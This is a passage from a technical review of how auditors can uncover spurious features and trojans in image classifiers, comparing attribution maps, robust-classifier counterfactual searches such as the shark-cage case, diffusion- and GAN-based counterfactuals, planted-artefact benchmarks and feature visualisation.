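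Even when the method succeeds, it doesn't show the artefact. The steepest curve may suggest which class is affected, but the final output is only a judgement of whether the network contains a trojan. The researchers used pictures that contained the trigger to illustrate what one ghost neuron responded to. Training the second network also requires hundreds of other networks already known to be trojaned or clean, which someone auditing a single shark classifier is unlikely to have.

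By contrast, *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) recovers the trigger, but only when it appears in an input. The method checks a network in use for unusual maps of the predicted class. It cuts out the most important region, pastes it onto 100 clean pictures, and flags the input if at least half of them change to the same class. It detected pictures containing a trigger with an AUC of 0.96.

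### What TrojAI found

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes a team that trained a program to recognise trojaned networks from their attribution maps. The program reached an AUC of up to 0.99 for networks that detect malicious PDF files. The maps explained the predicted class, so this result supports using attribution maps in general more than it supports computing them for a different class. According to the report, the results depend on the baseline, and the approach may not suit tasks such as locating objects in pictures.

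Another team examined agents trained to navigate a simulated world containing lava. They computed the slope of every possible action's score without showing the agent a trigger. In their example, lava lowered the score for moving towards it in a clean agent but not in a trojaned one. A program trained on these slopes detected trojaned agents with an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a new set of environments. Clean observations may have been enough because the trojan had changed how the agent responded to something ordinary and visible. It is less obvious that learning about cages would change how a classifier responds to coral.

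Reese and colleagues call reconstructing the trigger "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions. Networks also learn shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues describe these as "natural" trojans and report that some of the same methods can help find them. But an attacker can train a network until the trigger works almost every time, while a natural artefact may have a weaker and less consistent effect.

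### How far the objection goes

The objection holds when the auditor has pictures of other classes and some contain the artefact. For example, a "white shark" map computed on a picture of a caged tiger shark or an empty cage can mark the bars, so the auditor doesn't need a picture of a white shark. Boreiko and colleagues' remark is too broad for this situation. The auditor still has to choose the right class, notice the bars, and check that they affect the network's output, since maps also mark conspicuous objects that a network ignores.

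Computing the map for a class the model did not predict does not help if the auditor has only photographs of white sharks in open water, because the model already predicts "white shark" for them. An auditor with no pictures cannot compute a map.

If only coral reef images are available, the objection is partly right. The trojan experiments show that maps for unpredicted classes can reveal that a network has a fault, and sometimes which class is affected. They don't show that someone could recognise a cage by looking at such a map.

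*Rethinking interpretation* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) comes closest to that, with a method that combines the gradients from many pictures. The method starts with a black image as its pattern. In each of 650 steps, it subtracts the pattern from 128 photographs, averages their gradients for a chosen class, and adjusts the pattern to push more of the photographs towards that class. A limit on the pattern's overall size encourages coherent shapes, and a further stage removes noise.

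They applied this to three ImageNet networks with trojans and report that the result for the target class contained a "discernible visual footprint" of the trigger. One network classified any picture with a Nike logo as a castle, and traces of the logo appeared in its pattern for "castle". This identifies the artefact without a picture that contains it. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from three networks and a few illustrations, and all the triggers were clearly visible.

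Akhtar and Jalwana use the term "saliency map" for a new picture, built up over hundreds of steps to push photographs towards a class. It does not score the pixels of any particular photograph. Making bars appear in a reef requires repeatedly computing the gradient and changing the picture to follow it, which is much closer to what Boreiko and colleagues did than to computing an ordinary attribution map.

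## How did counterfactual images reveal shark cages without any image of a white shark?

Unlike Akhtar and Jalwana, who built one pattern from the gradients of many photographs, Boreiko and colleagues altered one photograph at a time. Their search needs only a classifier, a starting picture such as the coral reef, and the name of a target class, so it used no image of a white shark.

### What the search maximises

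The search looks for the picture x that solves this problem:

maximise log p_k(x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and every value in x lying between 0 and 1

x₀ is the starting picture, and p_k(x) is the probability of the target class k. The budget ε limits how far x can move from x₀. The second condition keeps every pixel between black and white, so that x remains a valid image. The formula doesn't specify what sharks or cages look like, so within these limits x can change in any way that raises the probability of "white shark".

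An older formulation multiplies the distance by a weight λ, adds it to the loss and minimises the total. Boreiko and colleagues prefer to set a budget for the distance because λ has no direct meaning. They recommend letting the user increase the budget and watch the picture change, since some pictures need a much larger change than others.

### Why the classifier has to be robust

The same formula describes a targeted adversarial attack. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the search reached high confidence in the target class without adding any visible feature of that class.

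*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can happen with an invented classification task. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Many weak features, say 10,000, each average 0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other, with random variation of about 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them gives the right label more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training favours the average. An attacker can reverse the answer by shifting every weak feature by 0.06, which is tiny compared with the random variation. A classifier that uses the strong feature is right only 95% of the time, but changing its answer requires changing that feature from −1 to 1, which anyone would notice.

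Adversarial training pushes a network towards features of the strong kind. It minimises the average over the training pictures of

max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ within a small limit

where L is the loss and y the correct label. At each step, the program first finds the small change to each training picture that most increases the loss, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed pictures. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of networks trained this way followed visible features such as edges, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. When they allowed much larger changes than in training, the altered pictures often looked like examples of another class.

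In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this to generate images. They raised the score of a chosen class on a robust classifier, which made features of that class appear. They also found a spurious feature, though they treated it as a nuisance. One of their classifiers for horses and zebras had apparently learned to rely on backgrounds, so raising the score changed the background instead of the animal.

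Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give the best explanation so far of why robust networks have readable gradients, in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Very few small changes to a photograph produce another plausible photograph. If a network's score hardly responds to the implausible changes, its gradient must lie almost entirely along the plausible ones, and they prove that the two properties are equivalent for very small changes. They argue that the gradients of an ideal classifier follow only the "signal", the part of the picture that carries information about the label, which can include a background correlated with the class. On this account, cage bars are as much a part of the signal for "white shark" as the shark is, so a readable gradient doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the right features.

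*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) addresses why the gradient maps of robust networks also tend to be sparse, with most values near zero. It studies a close relative of adversarial training with a limit on each pixel's change. For two-layer networks with two classes, it shows that in the limit of unlimited data and network width, this training penalises the sum of the absolute slopes, which favours a few large slopes over many small ones. The result fits the shark classifier only loosely, because that ResNet-50 got most of its adversarial training with an l2 limit, and the corresponding penalty does not favour sparse gradients.

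Some kinds of robustness work better than others. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) obtained visible class features with randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input. But when Boreiko and colleagues tested a network trained on small pictures with random noise, its counterfactuals showed few features of the target class, even though the network had some resistance to attacks.

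Robustness also reduces accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, while the robust one used to reveal the cages classified only 57.5% correctly. Under attacks with a quarter of the budget used for the counterfactuals, the robust network still scored 40.1% and the ordinary one 0.0%. The two may rely on different artefacts. Cage bars are easy to see, so adversarial training is unlikely to stop a network from using them, but it might well stop a network from using faint cues like the ones spread across the hospital radiographs. Finding no spurious features in a robust network would therefore not show that an ordinary network trained on the same data has none.

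There may be other ways to get visible features. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) made recognisable pictures with ordinary CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a text. They built each picture as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once while randomly shifting the picture and adding noise. They used no adversarial training or separate generator. However, they were not looking for spurious features, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Robust networks are also still used for counterfactuals. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to measure the distance between pictures.

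### How the choice of distance shapes the change

The budget depends on how one measures distance. The l_p distance between two pictures is

‖x − x₀‖_p = (Σ_j |x_j − x₀_j|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance, and with p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes. Earlier counterfactuals mostly used p = 2, but Boreiko and colleagues chose p = 1.5.

In the two-feature example, the white-shark score is 2s + 3c, where s is shark shape and c is cage, and the coral-reef score is always 1. The reef starts at s = 0 and c = 0. The search increases s and c until an extra bit of budget would raise the score equally in either place. Ignoring the upper limit of 1 on each feature, that happens when

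c / s = (3/2)^(1/(p − 1))

The table shows the smallest change that brings "white shark" level with "coral reef". The ratio of shark to cage in that change is 2:3 for l2 and 4:9 for l1.5. As p approaches 1, the whole change goes to the cage.

| Distance | Shark added | Cage added | Cage's share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 60% |
| l1.5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 69% |
| l1 | 0 | 0.33 | 100% |

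A sparser search thus shows the feature with the largest weight more clearly. With l1, the altered reef image contains a third of a cage and no shark.

With real pictures, l1 was the worst choice, although the example suggests it should be the best. A cage takes up thousands of pixels, but an l1 search puts the budget into the few pixels with the steepest slopes and pushes them to extreme colours, which produces bright specks. An l2 search instead changes the whole picture, including background unrelated to the target class. If one pixel's slope is ten times another's, l2 changes it ten times as much and l1.5 a hundred times as much, as long as neither pixel reaches black or white.

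For most ImageNet pictures, Boreiko and colleagues used a budget of 50 with l1.5 and 12 with l2. Either budget is enough to change roughly 4,000 of a picture's 150,528 values by a fifth of their range. But the l1.5 budget leaves less room for slight changes everywhere. Spread evenly over the picture, it allows each value to change by only 1.8% of its range, compared with 3.1% for the l2 budget.

Eighteen machine-learning researchers, none of whom worked on such images, judged counterfactuals for 94 target images. They could tick any of three descriptions for each picture.

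| Distance | Realistic | Has meaningful features of the target class | Subtle but understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| l1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| l2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

l1.5 clearly did better than l2 on subtlety (p = 0.00005). The evidence that it did better on realism is weaker (p = 0.02), especially because the test treats all ratings as independent even though each person gave many. The two did about equally well at adding meaningful features.

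The study measured the quality of the pictures, and nobody had to find a spurious feature. The choice between l1.5 and l2 seems to matter less for finding such features. In an appendix, Boreiko and colleagues retested their three discoveries with the other distances. The l2 counterfactuals also showed the cage, the text and the human features, but the l1 counterfactuals had too many flaws to be useful.

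### How the search moves through the picture

A standard attack takes a step along the gradient and then returns to the nearest picture within the budget. No efficient way of finding that nearest picture exists for l1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the allowed region. At each step it computes the gradient g of log p_k at the current picture x, finds the allowed picture z that would be best if the slopes stayed constant, and moves part of the way there:

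new x = (1 − γ) · x + γ · z

Their formula for z takes the limits of black and white into account. With l1.5, z differs from the starting picture at pixel value j by

min(r_j, (|g_j| / 1.5μ)²), in the direction of g_j

where r_j is the room left before the value reaches 0 or 1, and μ is a number chosen so that the change uses up the budget.

The fraction γ at step i is M / (2 + √i). M starts at 2, and the program cuts it by a quarter whenever progress stalls, hence the name Auto-Frank-Wolfe. The steps shrink as the program runs, with γ falling from 0.67 at step 1 to 0.19 or less at step 75. The program runs 75 steps from each of five random starts and keeps the picture with the highest probability for the target class. In a comparison with hand-tuned versions of Frank–Wolfe, it ranked first with 75 steps and second with 25 and 125.

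In the two-feature example, the slopes never change, so z is the same at every step and the search needs only the first gradient. In a real network, each step changes the slopes. Once a faint line appears in the reef, activations that respond to lines may rise, so extending the line may raise the score more than it would have at the start. This is presumably how thousands of separate pixel changes form a grid.

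### Cages, watermarks and anglers

Boreiko and colleagues noticed the cages while making counterfactuals for the shark classes. Grids appeared "very frequently" when the target was "white shark", but not when it was "tiger shark" or "hammerhead". In counterfactuals made from the same reef photograph, the "tiger shark" version showed a shark entering from the left, while the "white shark" version showed a grid and no shark.

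That comparison is better evidence than the grid alone. An odd pattern could come from the search, the photograph or a general weakness of the classifier, but all three were the same in both searches, and only the target class differed.

The second discovery began with counterfactuals for "granny smith", which consistently contained text-like shapes, for example on a photograph of a bell pepper. Few training pictures of these apples contain any text besides watermarks, so Boreiko and colleagues guessed that watermarks were responsible. The 90 watermarked training pictures and the test with a pasted watermark supported this.

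Some counterfactuals for "tench", a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, contained human fingers and even faces. Researchers already knew that ImageNet's tench pictures often include people, so this result is a useful check that the method can recover a known spurious feature.

These are three selected cases. The paper doesn't report how many classes the researchers examined, how often the grid appeared, or how many known spurious features the search missed. It lists three reasons a counterfactual may look meaningless: the budget is too small, the classifier has not learned the right features, or it has learned spurious ones. An auditor may not be able to tell which reason applies from one strange image.

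The classifier's high confidence doesn't show that the bars alone produced the answer "white shark" either. The search could change the image by up to four times the amount at which the paper measured the classifier's robustness, so changes too faint to notice could also have contributed. Adding a real cage to the reef photograph would test the effect of the bars by themselves.

### When the search misses the cage

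In the thresholded version of the example, the white-shark score is 2s + 6·max(0, c − 0.5). A complete cage still adds 3 points and a complete shark only 2. But at the reef the slope is 2 for the shark and 0 for the cage, so a search that starts there adds only shark. With enough budget, it ends at a complete shark, which the classifier labels "white shark" with 73% probability. The search never reaches a complete cage, which would give 88%. The auditor sees only a shark and has no reason to suspect that the classifier also relies on cages.

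Random restarts can solve this in the example, because a start with more than half a cage has a slope of 6 for the cage, which the search follows. As with SmoothGrad, random noise probably helps much less with real pixels. A starting picture with a fence in it, or a generator that can add whole objects, might help more. The early steps of the search may also draw streaks that push some activation past its threshold. The search evidently found some route from the reef photograph to the grid, but a counterfactual without an artefact is weak evidence that the classifier has no spurious features.

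Even when the search works, it shows only one way of changing the answer. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) warn that the smallest change may exploit a local quirk of the classifier that reveals little about its general behaviour. They recommend producing several counterfactuals and preventing each new one from repeating earlier changes. In the first version of the example, an l1 search would show the cage, then the shark once the cage was ruled out. In the thresholded version, the first search would show the shark, but with the shark ruled out, every slope would be zero and the search would stop.

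### Could an attribution map have done the same?

Boreiko and colleagues never tested their claim about attribution methods, so readers have to judge it by what the counterfactual search does that an attribution map can't.

The first step of the search is very close to an attribution map. Hesse and colleagues point out that the gradient in a targeted attack is a kind of non-target attribution. If the search starts from the reef image, its first step uses the gradient of log p for "white shark". With l1.5, the first change to the image is that gradient with each value squared and its sign kept, apart from scaling and the limits at black and white. Anyone with ordinary attribution software could draw this map.

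Being able to choose "white shark" as the target is therefore not an advantage of counterfactuals. They also take more work. One search runs 75 steps from each of five starting points, so it needs 375 gradients, while a gradient map needs one. Checking 100 photographs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 37.5 million gradients, and someone would still have to look at the results.

Robust training can be used with gradient maps too, and it makes them more readable. A fair comparison would compute the robust classifier's white-shark gradient map for the reef photograph and ask people whether they can see bars in it. The map would probably show fragments of lines at best.

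An attribution map uses only the first gradient, which describes a tiny change to the original reef image. The search makes that change, computes the gradient again on the altered image, and repeats these steps until the bars are dark enough to see. It also produces a new image to show to the classifier, which a map does not. The classifier labels this image "white shark", although a person can see that it contains no shark.

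The remark by Boreiko and colleagues is therefore right when the picture shows a reef with no cage and the method can mark only what is present, as Integrated Gradients and occlusion do. It is too broad because the raw gradient may contain a trace of the missing cage, and because some pictures of other classes, like the caged tiger shark, do show a cage.

The phrase "even without images of white-sharks" also needs some qualification, because Boreiko and colleagues looked at the white-shark training pictures to learn that the grid produced by the search represented a diving cage. They traced the text to watermarks in the same way. Without those pictures, an auditor would have detected that the classifier relies on something like a grid and might have guessed that it was a cage, but would have had to test the guess on pictures of cages from another source.

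Training the classifier also required white-shark pictures. Adversarial training uses the whole training set, so an auditor who receives an ordinary classifier without its data can't make it robust this way and then run the search. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to ordinary classifiers by adding a diffusion model and using gradients from a separate robust network. The cages and anglers appeared again with the robust classifier, but only in some cases with two ordinary classifiers that were more accurate.

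## Can the image generator hide or invent the artefact?

Newer methods get readable counterfactuals from ordinary classifiers by using a generator, a separate model trained to produce realistic pictures. The generator makes an altered reef photograph still look like a real one. But the result then depends on both models, and the auditor wants to learn only about the classifier.

### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

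The usual generator for this purpose is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so the picture gradually disappears. A network learns to estimate the noise in x_t. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

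Augustin and colleagues start from a photograph instead. They add noise up to step 100 of 200, which leaves much of the layout in place, and then let the diffusion model remove it. At each step they estimate the clean picture, give that estimate to the classifier, and push the picture in this direction:

0.1 · g/‖g‖ − 0.15 · d/‖d‖

Here g is the gradient of the log probability of the target class, and d is the gradient of the l1 distance from the original photograph. The first term moves the picture towards the target class, and the second keeps it close to the original. Because the formula divides each gradient by its length, the same two weights work for different pictures and classifiers. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels, so information about what counts as a "white shark" has to come from the classifier.

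With an ordinary classifier, this procedure still produced almost no visible change. The researchers therefore added the gradient of a robust classifier, but limited how far it could turn the search away from the ordinary classifier's gradient. If the two gradients are more than 30 degrees apart, the search moves in the direction

cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w ≈ 0.87 · v + 0.5 · w

where v is the ordinary classifier's gradient and w is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to it, both scaled to length 1. A small enough step in this direction always raises the ordinary classifier's probability for the target class. When the researchers set the limit at 15 degrees or less, the pictures often showed no features of that class.

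Most of the direction comes from the ordinary classifier, but much of what a person can see may come from the robust one. The robust classifier is a third model that could add a feature or fail to supply one. Augustin and colleagues tried three robust classifiers and found that changing the classifier altered the pictures only about as much as changing the random seed. This is somewhat reassuring, but all three were ImageNet classifiers and could share the same spurious features.

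Bender and colleagues group this method with DiG-IN (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024). Both encode the photograph once and then adjust the encoding, guided by the classifier.

These methods are slow. In 2022, a batch of six counterfactuals for an ordinary classifier took five minutes. At that rate, checking 100 photographs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 58 days.

### Bees, tigers and a missing watermark

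The diffusion method revealed two problems besides cages and anglers. Counterfactuals for the target "bee" contained flowers but no bee, and those for "tiger cat" contained a tiger's face. Both problems appeared with the robust classifier and with two ordinary ones, Swin and ConvNeXt, though to different degrees.

ImageNet's bee pictures often show flowers much larger than the bee, and its "tiger cat" pictures include actual tigers, although "tiger" is a separate class. The tiger faces are therefore evidence of wrong labels more than of a spurious feature in the usual sense. As with the shark cages, the researchers looked at training pictures of the class to explain what they had found.

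The generator is an unlikely source of the flower when an image that the classifier labels "bee" shows a flower but no bee. The generator learned from the same photographs, so it probably also tends to draw flowers and bees together, but that tendency would have produced a bee as well.

The third earlier discovery, for "granny smith", did not fully carry over: text appeared in the robust classifier's counterfactuals but not in those for Swin or ConvNeXt. Augustin and colleagues suggest that these two may rely less on the watermark because they were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, but say that confirming this would take a more detailed analysis. Alternatively, both classifiers may associate watermarks with apples, and the method failed to draw one.

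The diffusion model can draw text, since it did so for the robust classifier. The robust gradient was not the obstacle either, because it came from that same classifier. This favours the first explanation. But the 30-degree limit may still have kept the search from reaching the text, and an accurate ordinary classifier can have this fault. Pasted watermarks badly misled one in the tests by Boreiko and colleagues. That classifier would have been a useful control, because if the diffusion method had drawn no text for it either, the absence of text for Swin and ConvNeXt would mean little.

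An auditor who suspects watermarks can distinguish the two explanations with two tests. Pasting a watermark onto a picture without apples shows whether the classifier responds to it, without using the generator. Passing a watermarked picture through the generator without requesting any change shows whether the generator preserves the watermark. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular feature has nothing to test this way, and can only repeat the search with another generator to see whether different features appear.

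### How a generator hides a cage, and how it invents one

The two-feature example shows why a realistic picture can mislead. Suppose a generator can add a shark, a cage or both to the reef, and an idealised method keeps every picture that the classifier labels "white shark". The coral-reef score is still 1. The faulty classifier's white-shark score is 2s + 3c, so the method keeps all three kinds of picture, while the sound classifier's score is 5s, so it keeps only those with a shark. The table shows what an auditor would find with four invented generators.

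| What the generator draws | Faulty classifier | Sound classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Shark, cage, or both, equally often | One third of each | Half shark alone, half both |
| 100 sharks alone and 200 with cages for each cage alone | 33% shark alone, 66% both, 0.3% cage alone | 33% shark alone, 67% both |
| Sharks but never cages | Shark alone | Shark alone |
| Cages but never sharks | Cage alone | Nothing |

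With the second generator, two thirds of the pictures contain a cage whichever classifier the auditor is checking, so an auditor could easily conclude that the sound classifier relies on cages. Only a picture of a cage without a shark would prove the fault, and the generator almost never produces one because that combination was rare in its training data. With the third generator, the faulty classifier looks sound.

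Real methods follow gradients instead of sorting finished pictures, but they can fail in the same ways. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) built a diffusion model with an internal layer of named attributes, such as "smiling". The user sets an attribute and the model redraws the face. The classifier's gradient determines only which regions may change, so what appears there depends on the generator.

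The new method's attempts to add a smile changed the classifier's answer 97.9% of the time. Its attempts to add a beard to a woman's face did so only 1.3% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a version of Augustin and colleagues' method. Bearded women are rare in CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs used to train both generators, and the new method left these faces mostly unchanged.

Oueslati and colleagues count this as a strength because the older method's beards looked pasted on. For an auditor it is a serious weakness, because a picture of a woman with a beard would show whether a classifier uses beards to recognise men, just as a picture of a cage without a shark shows whether it uses cages to recognise sharks.

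The same experiments illustrate the opposite error. When the researchers changed a face from female to male, the image generator removed makeup but kept long hair, since CelebA includes men with long hair. The researchers attribute such edits to correlations in the training data, but an auditor could mistake the missing makeup for evidence about the classifier.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that hides spurious features on purpose. A separate network splits the classifier's activations into causes of the label and spurious factors, and the search is penalised for changing the spurious ones. Qiao, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may rely on these factors, but argue that changing them seldom gives a useful explanation. That may suit someone who wants advice on how to get a different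 decision, but if the method worked perfectly on the white-shark classifier, it would never draw a cage and so would not reveal any reliance on cages.

Realism is a poor guide to whether a counterfactual describes the classifier. In the study by Augustin and colleagues, 20 people rated counterfactuals from methods including Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method adapted for the purpose. They found 52% of Blended Diffusion's pictures realistic but only 39% meaningful, compared with 35% and 62% for the researchers' own method. Blended Diffusion hardly changed the picture when it had to turn a siamang into a gorilla, so 80% of the raters called the result realistic and only 20% called it meaningful.

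### Editing in a GAN's latent space

A GAN is an older kind of generator, trained against a second network that learns to tell its pictures from real ones. Some versions include an encoder, E, that compresses a picture into a list of numbers, z, and a decoder, D, that turns the list back into a picture. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, edit the list instead of the pixels:

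z′ = z − λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

Here f is the classifier's output. The program increases λ until f has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The researchers then run other classifiers on the edited face and divide the change in each one's output by the change in f. A ratio near 1 suggests that the other classifier uses the same features as the original.

To test this, they planted a fault in a "smiling" classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to its output. In their example picture, the ratio for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed. The generator neither hid the planted feature nor changed the eyebrows when the classifier did not use them.

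The same paper has some evidence that generators don't always invent correlated features. In CelebA, being male and having a big nose are correlated, and so were the classifiers' outputs for the two attributes. But editing a face to lower one output had little effect on the other.

"Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly related in the data but strongly linked in the edited pictures. Cohen and colleagues attribute this link to the classifier, but a generator that changes the nose whenever it changes the mouth would produce the same result. They did not repeat the test with a second generator.

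Their procedure also removes features from pictures that the classifier already assigns to the class. For the shark classifier, it would normally start with pictures of white sharks.

### Tests with planted artefacts

In June 2025, Bender and colleagues argued that research on counterfactuals had focused too much on realism and small changes. They proposed three other criteria, taken from a 1993 list for expert systems. *Fidelity* means the change reflects what the classifier generally responds to. *Understandability* means only a few features change, and *sufficiency* means the method provides enough different counterfactuals to act on.

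SCE's developers compared it with three earlier diffusion methods, ACE, DiME and FastDiME. SCE searches for image changes using a smoother copy of the classifier, passes the gradients through a diffusion model, and undoes unneeded changes at every step. In one test, the artefact was a copyright tag that appeared mostly with smiling faces. In another, called Square, the classifier was supposed to judge the brightness of a small square but had learned to use the brightness of the background.

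The researchers trained a second network to imitate the classifier and checked whether the counterfactuals changed the second network's prediction too, to catch changes that exploit a quirk of one network. For Square, they also compared how often the counterfactuals changed the background with how often the classifier relied on it. A score of 100 means the two rates match.

| Method | Tag: answer changed | Tag: share confirmed by second network | Square: answer changed | Square: background score |
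|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 3.4% | 36.7 |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 31.9% | 0.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 24.0% | 7.4 |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 103.9 |

DiME changed the classifier's answer for most of the faces, but nearly nine in ten of those changes did not change the second network's answer. On Square, it never showed the feature that the classifier used. All three older methods use a diffusion model to keep their pictures realistic, so using a generator does not guarantee that a counterfactual reveals the artefact.

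The diffusion model does help, however. Without it, the share of SCE's Square changes that the second network confirmed fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. SCE did less well on a vision transformer, a different type of classifier. With the copyright tag, it changed 66.5% of the classifier's answers, and the second network confirmed 63.9% of those changes.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, introduced a much faster approach, DiDAE. A large general-purpose image model turns the photograph into a list of numbers, z. A dictionary of directions, v_k, divides the list into components such as hair colour, each with an amount c_k. The method changes one amount and gives the new list to a diffusion model, which draws the picture:

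z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) · v_k

This takes no gradient search, so DiDAE produced about 64 counterfactuals a second on Square, while SCE took about 50 seconds for each. In this first test, DiDAE changed the answers of both the classifier and its imitation for only 17.5% of the Square pictures, compared with 36.0% for SCE. For a classifier of blond hair that had learned to use gender, the figures were 42.0% for DiDAE and 92.0% for SCE. Bender and Morik suspect that encoding the photograph blurred some of its detail. Such blurring might erase an artefact as fine as watermark text.

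In October 2026, Bender, Kunz and colleagues described an improved version in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They used an encoding step that loses less detail, and moved each component only to the highest or lowest amount found in real pictures. They also added a test on tissue samples in which the hospital a sample came from predicted whether it contained a tumour. The table gives the share of pictures for which a counterfactual changed both networks' answers.

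| Method | Square | Blond hair | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 8.0% | 19.5% | 49.5% |
| ACE | 1.2% | 25.0% | 19.0% |
| FastDiME | 6.9% | 8.4% | 34.6% |
| SCE | 92.1% | 96.5% | 43.0% |
| DiDAE | 81.9% | 58.9% | 58.3% |

These numbers need some caution. SCE's result on Square rose from 36.0% in January to 92.1% in October, so it depends heavily on the details of the test. The October figures count only the more convincing of two attempts for each picture, which may explain part of the rise. The two leading methods also come from the same group as all three benchmarks.

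The October paper identifies a deeper problem with the measure, which is that a meaningless pattern can fool every network trained on the same data and so pass the test. SCE often changed the "blond" answer by painting masks and textures that did not look like part of a face. The paper therefore gives more weight to whether a classifier improves after retraining on the counterfactuals. By that standard, DiDAE did better than SCE on blond hair and worse on Square.

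### Artefacts in ImageNet photographs

DiDAE can also search for an artefact that nobody has named. It approximates the classifier with a simple formula over a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, generates images with the changes that should alter the classifier's answer according to the formula, and runs the real classifier on them. It then ranks the directions by how often the answer changes and the intended component also moves as requested.

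Bender, Kunz and colleagues planted a fault in a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats by training it only on fireboats with water jets and lifeboats without them. The formula predicted that changing the water jet would alter 444 of the classifier's answers. When the change was drawn, it altered 109, and 92 passed the final check. The water jet ranked first. But the researchers had used the dictionary's water-jet direction to choose the training pictures, so the artefact was certain to have an entry in the dictionary. They describe the result as a check on the ranking, not a discovery.

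A direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire" had 309 predicted changes, but drawing it confirmed only 4. The researchers take this as a reason to check every direction by drawing it. The generator could equally be hiding a real effect, because a direction it draws badly would also lose most of its predicted changes. The researchers report that drawing confirmed far fewer predictions on ImageNet than on faces or squares.

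On an unaltered classifier of freight and passenger cars, the method found graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported, and a new artefact, railway tracks. Some of the pictures showed an empty track, which the classifier still labelled "freight car". However, the generator often rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding rails, so it is hard to tell which part of the scene changed the classifier's answer. The direction turned out to represent a view straight down a receding line. The fault was minor, since the classifier mislabelled only 2 of the 45 test pictures with tracks.

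### If the generator has no pictures of the affected class either

Boreiko and colleagues found the cage without starting from a white-shark picture, but the diffusion model that later reproduced the result had been trained on all of ImageNet, including its pictures of white sharks and cages. An auditor who has no white-shark pictures might have to use a generator that was also trained without them.

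That need not be a problem for cages. The generator must be able to draw the artefact, but it could learn bars and fences from many other photographs. Deliberately leaving the affected class out of the generator's training data might even make a spurious feature easier to recognise, as the last row of the table of invented generators suggests. If the generator cannot draw a shark, any picture the classifier labels "white shark" must get that label from something else, and a sound classifier would give no picture that label. None of the studies described here tried this.

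A generator is less likely to reproduce an artefact that appears only in the missing pictures. Suppose staff at the NIH wanted to check the 2018 pneumonia classifier and trained a generator on their own radiographs. These would include many examples of pneumonia but none of Mount Sinai's metal token, so the generator would be unlikely to draw the token. A general-purpose generator trained on web photographs would probably do no better.

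The tissue test comes closest to this situation. Every tumour sample in the training data came from one hospital and every healthy sample from the other, so the data contained no healthy tissue with the first hospital's staining. SCE succeeded on 43.0% of these pictures, compared with 96.5% of the faces, where a few exceptions to the correlation remained. Tissue differs from faces in many other ways, so the missing combination may not be the main cause of the lower success rate. Augustin and colleagues also found that their method could fail when the starting picture was unlike the target class, as it would be for anyone who has no pictures of that class and has to start from a coral reef.

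## Can an artefact be reconstructed from the model with few or no images?

A counterfactual search alters one photograph, so its result can depend on that photograph and on quirks in how the classifier treats similar images. An auditor can instead look for a single feature that pushes any photograph towards a class, or generate a picture of the class without a starting photograph. Much of this work comes from research on trojans.

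### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise a class score:

maximise f_k(x) − λ · R(x)

R(x) penalises pictures that look like noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no photographs, so an auditor who has only the classifier can use it. Researchers often also restrict how the picture is built. It can be a sum of waves of different frequencies (a Fourier representation), or the output of a small network that turns each pixel's position into a colour (a CPPN), which favours smooth shapes.

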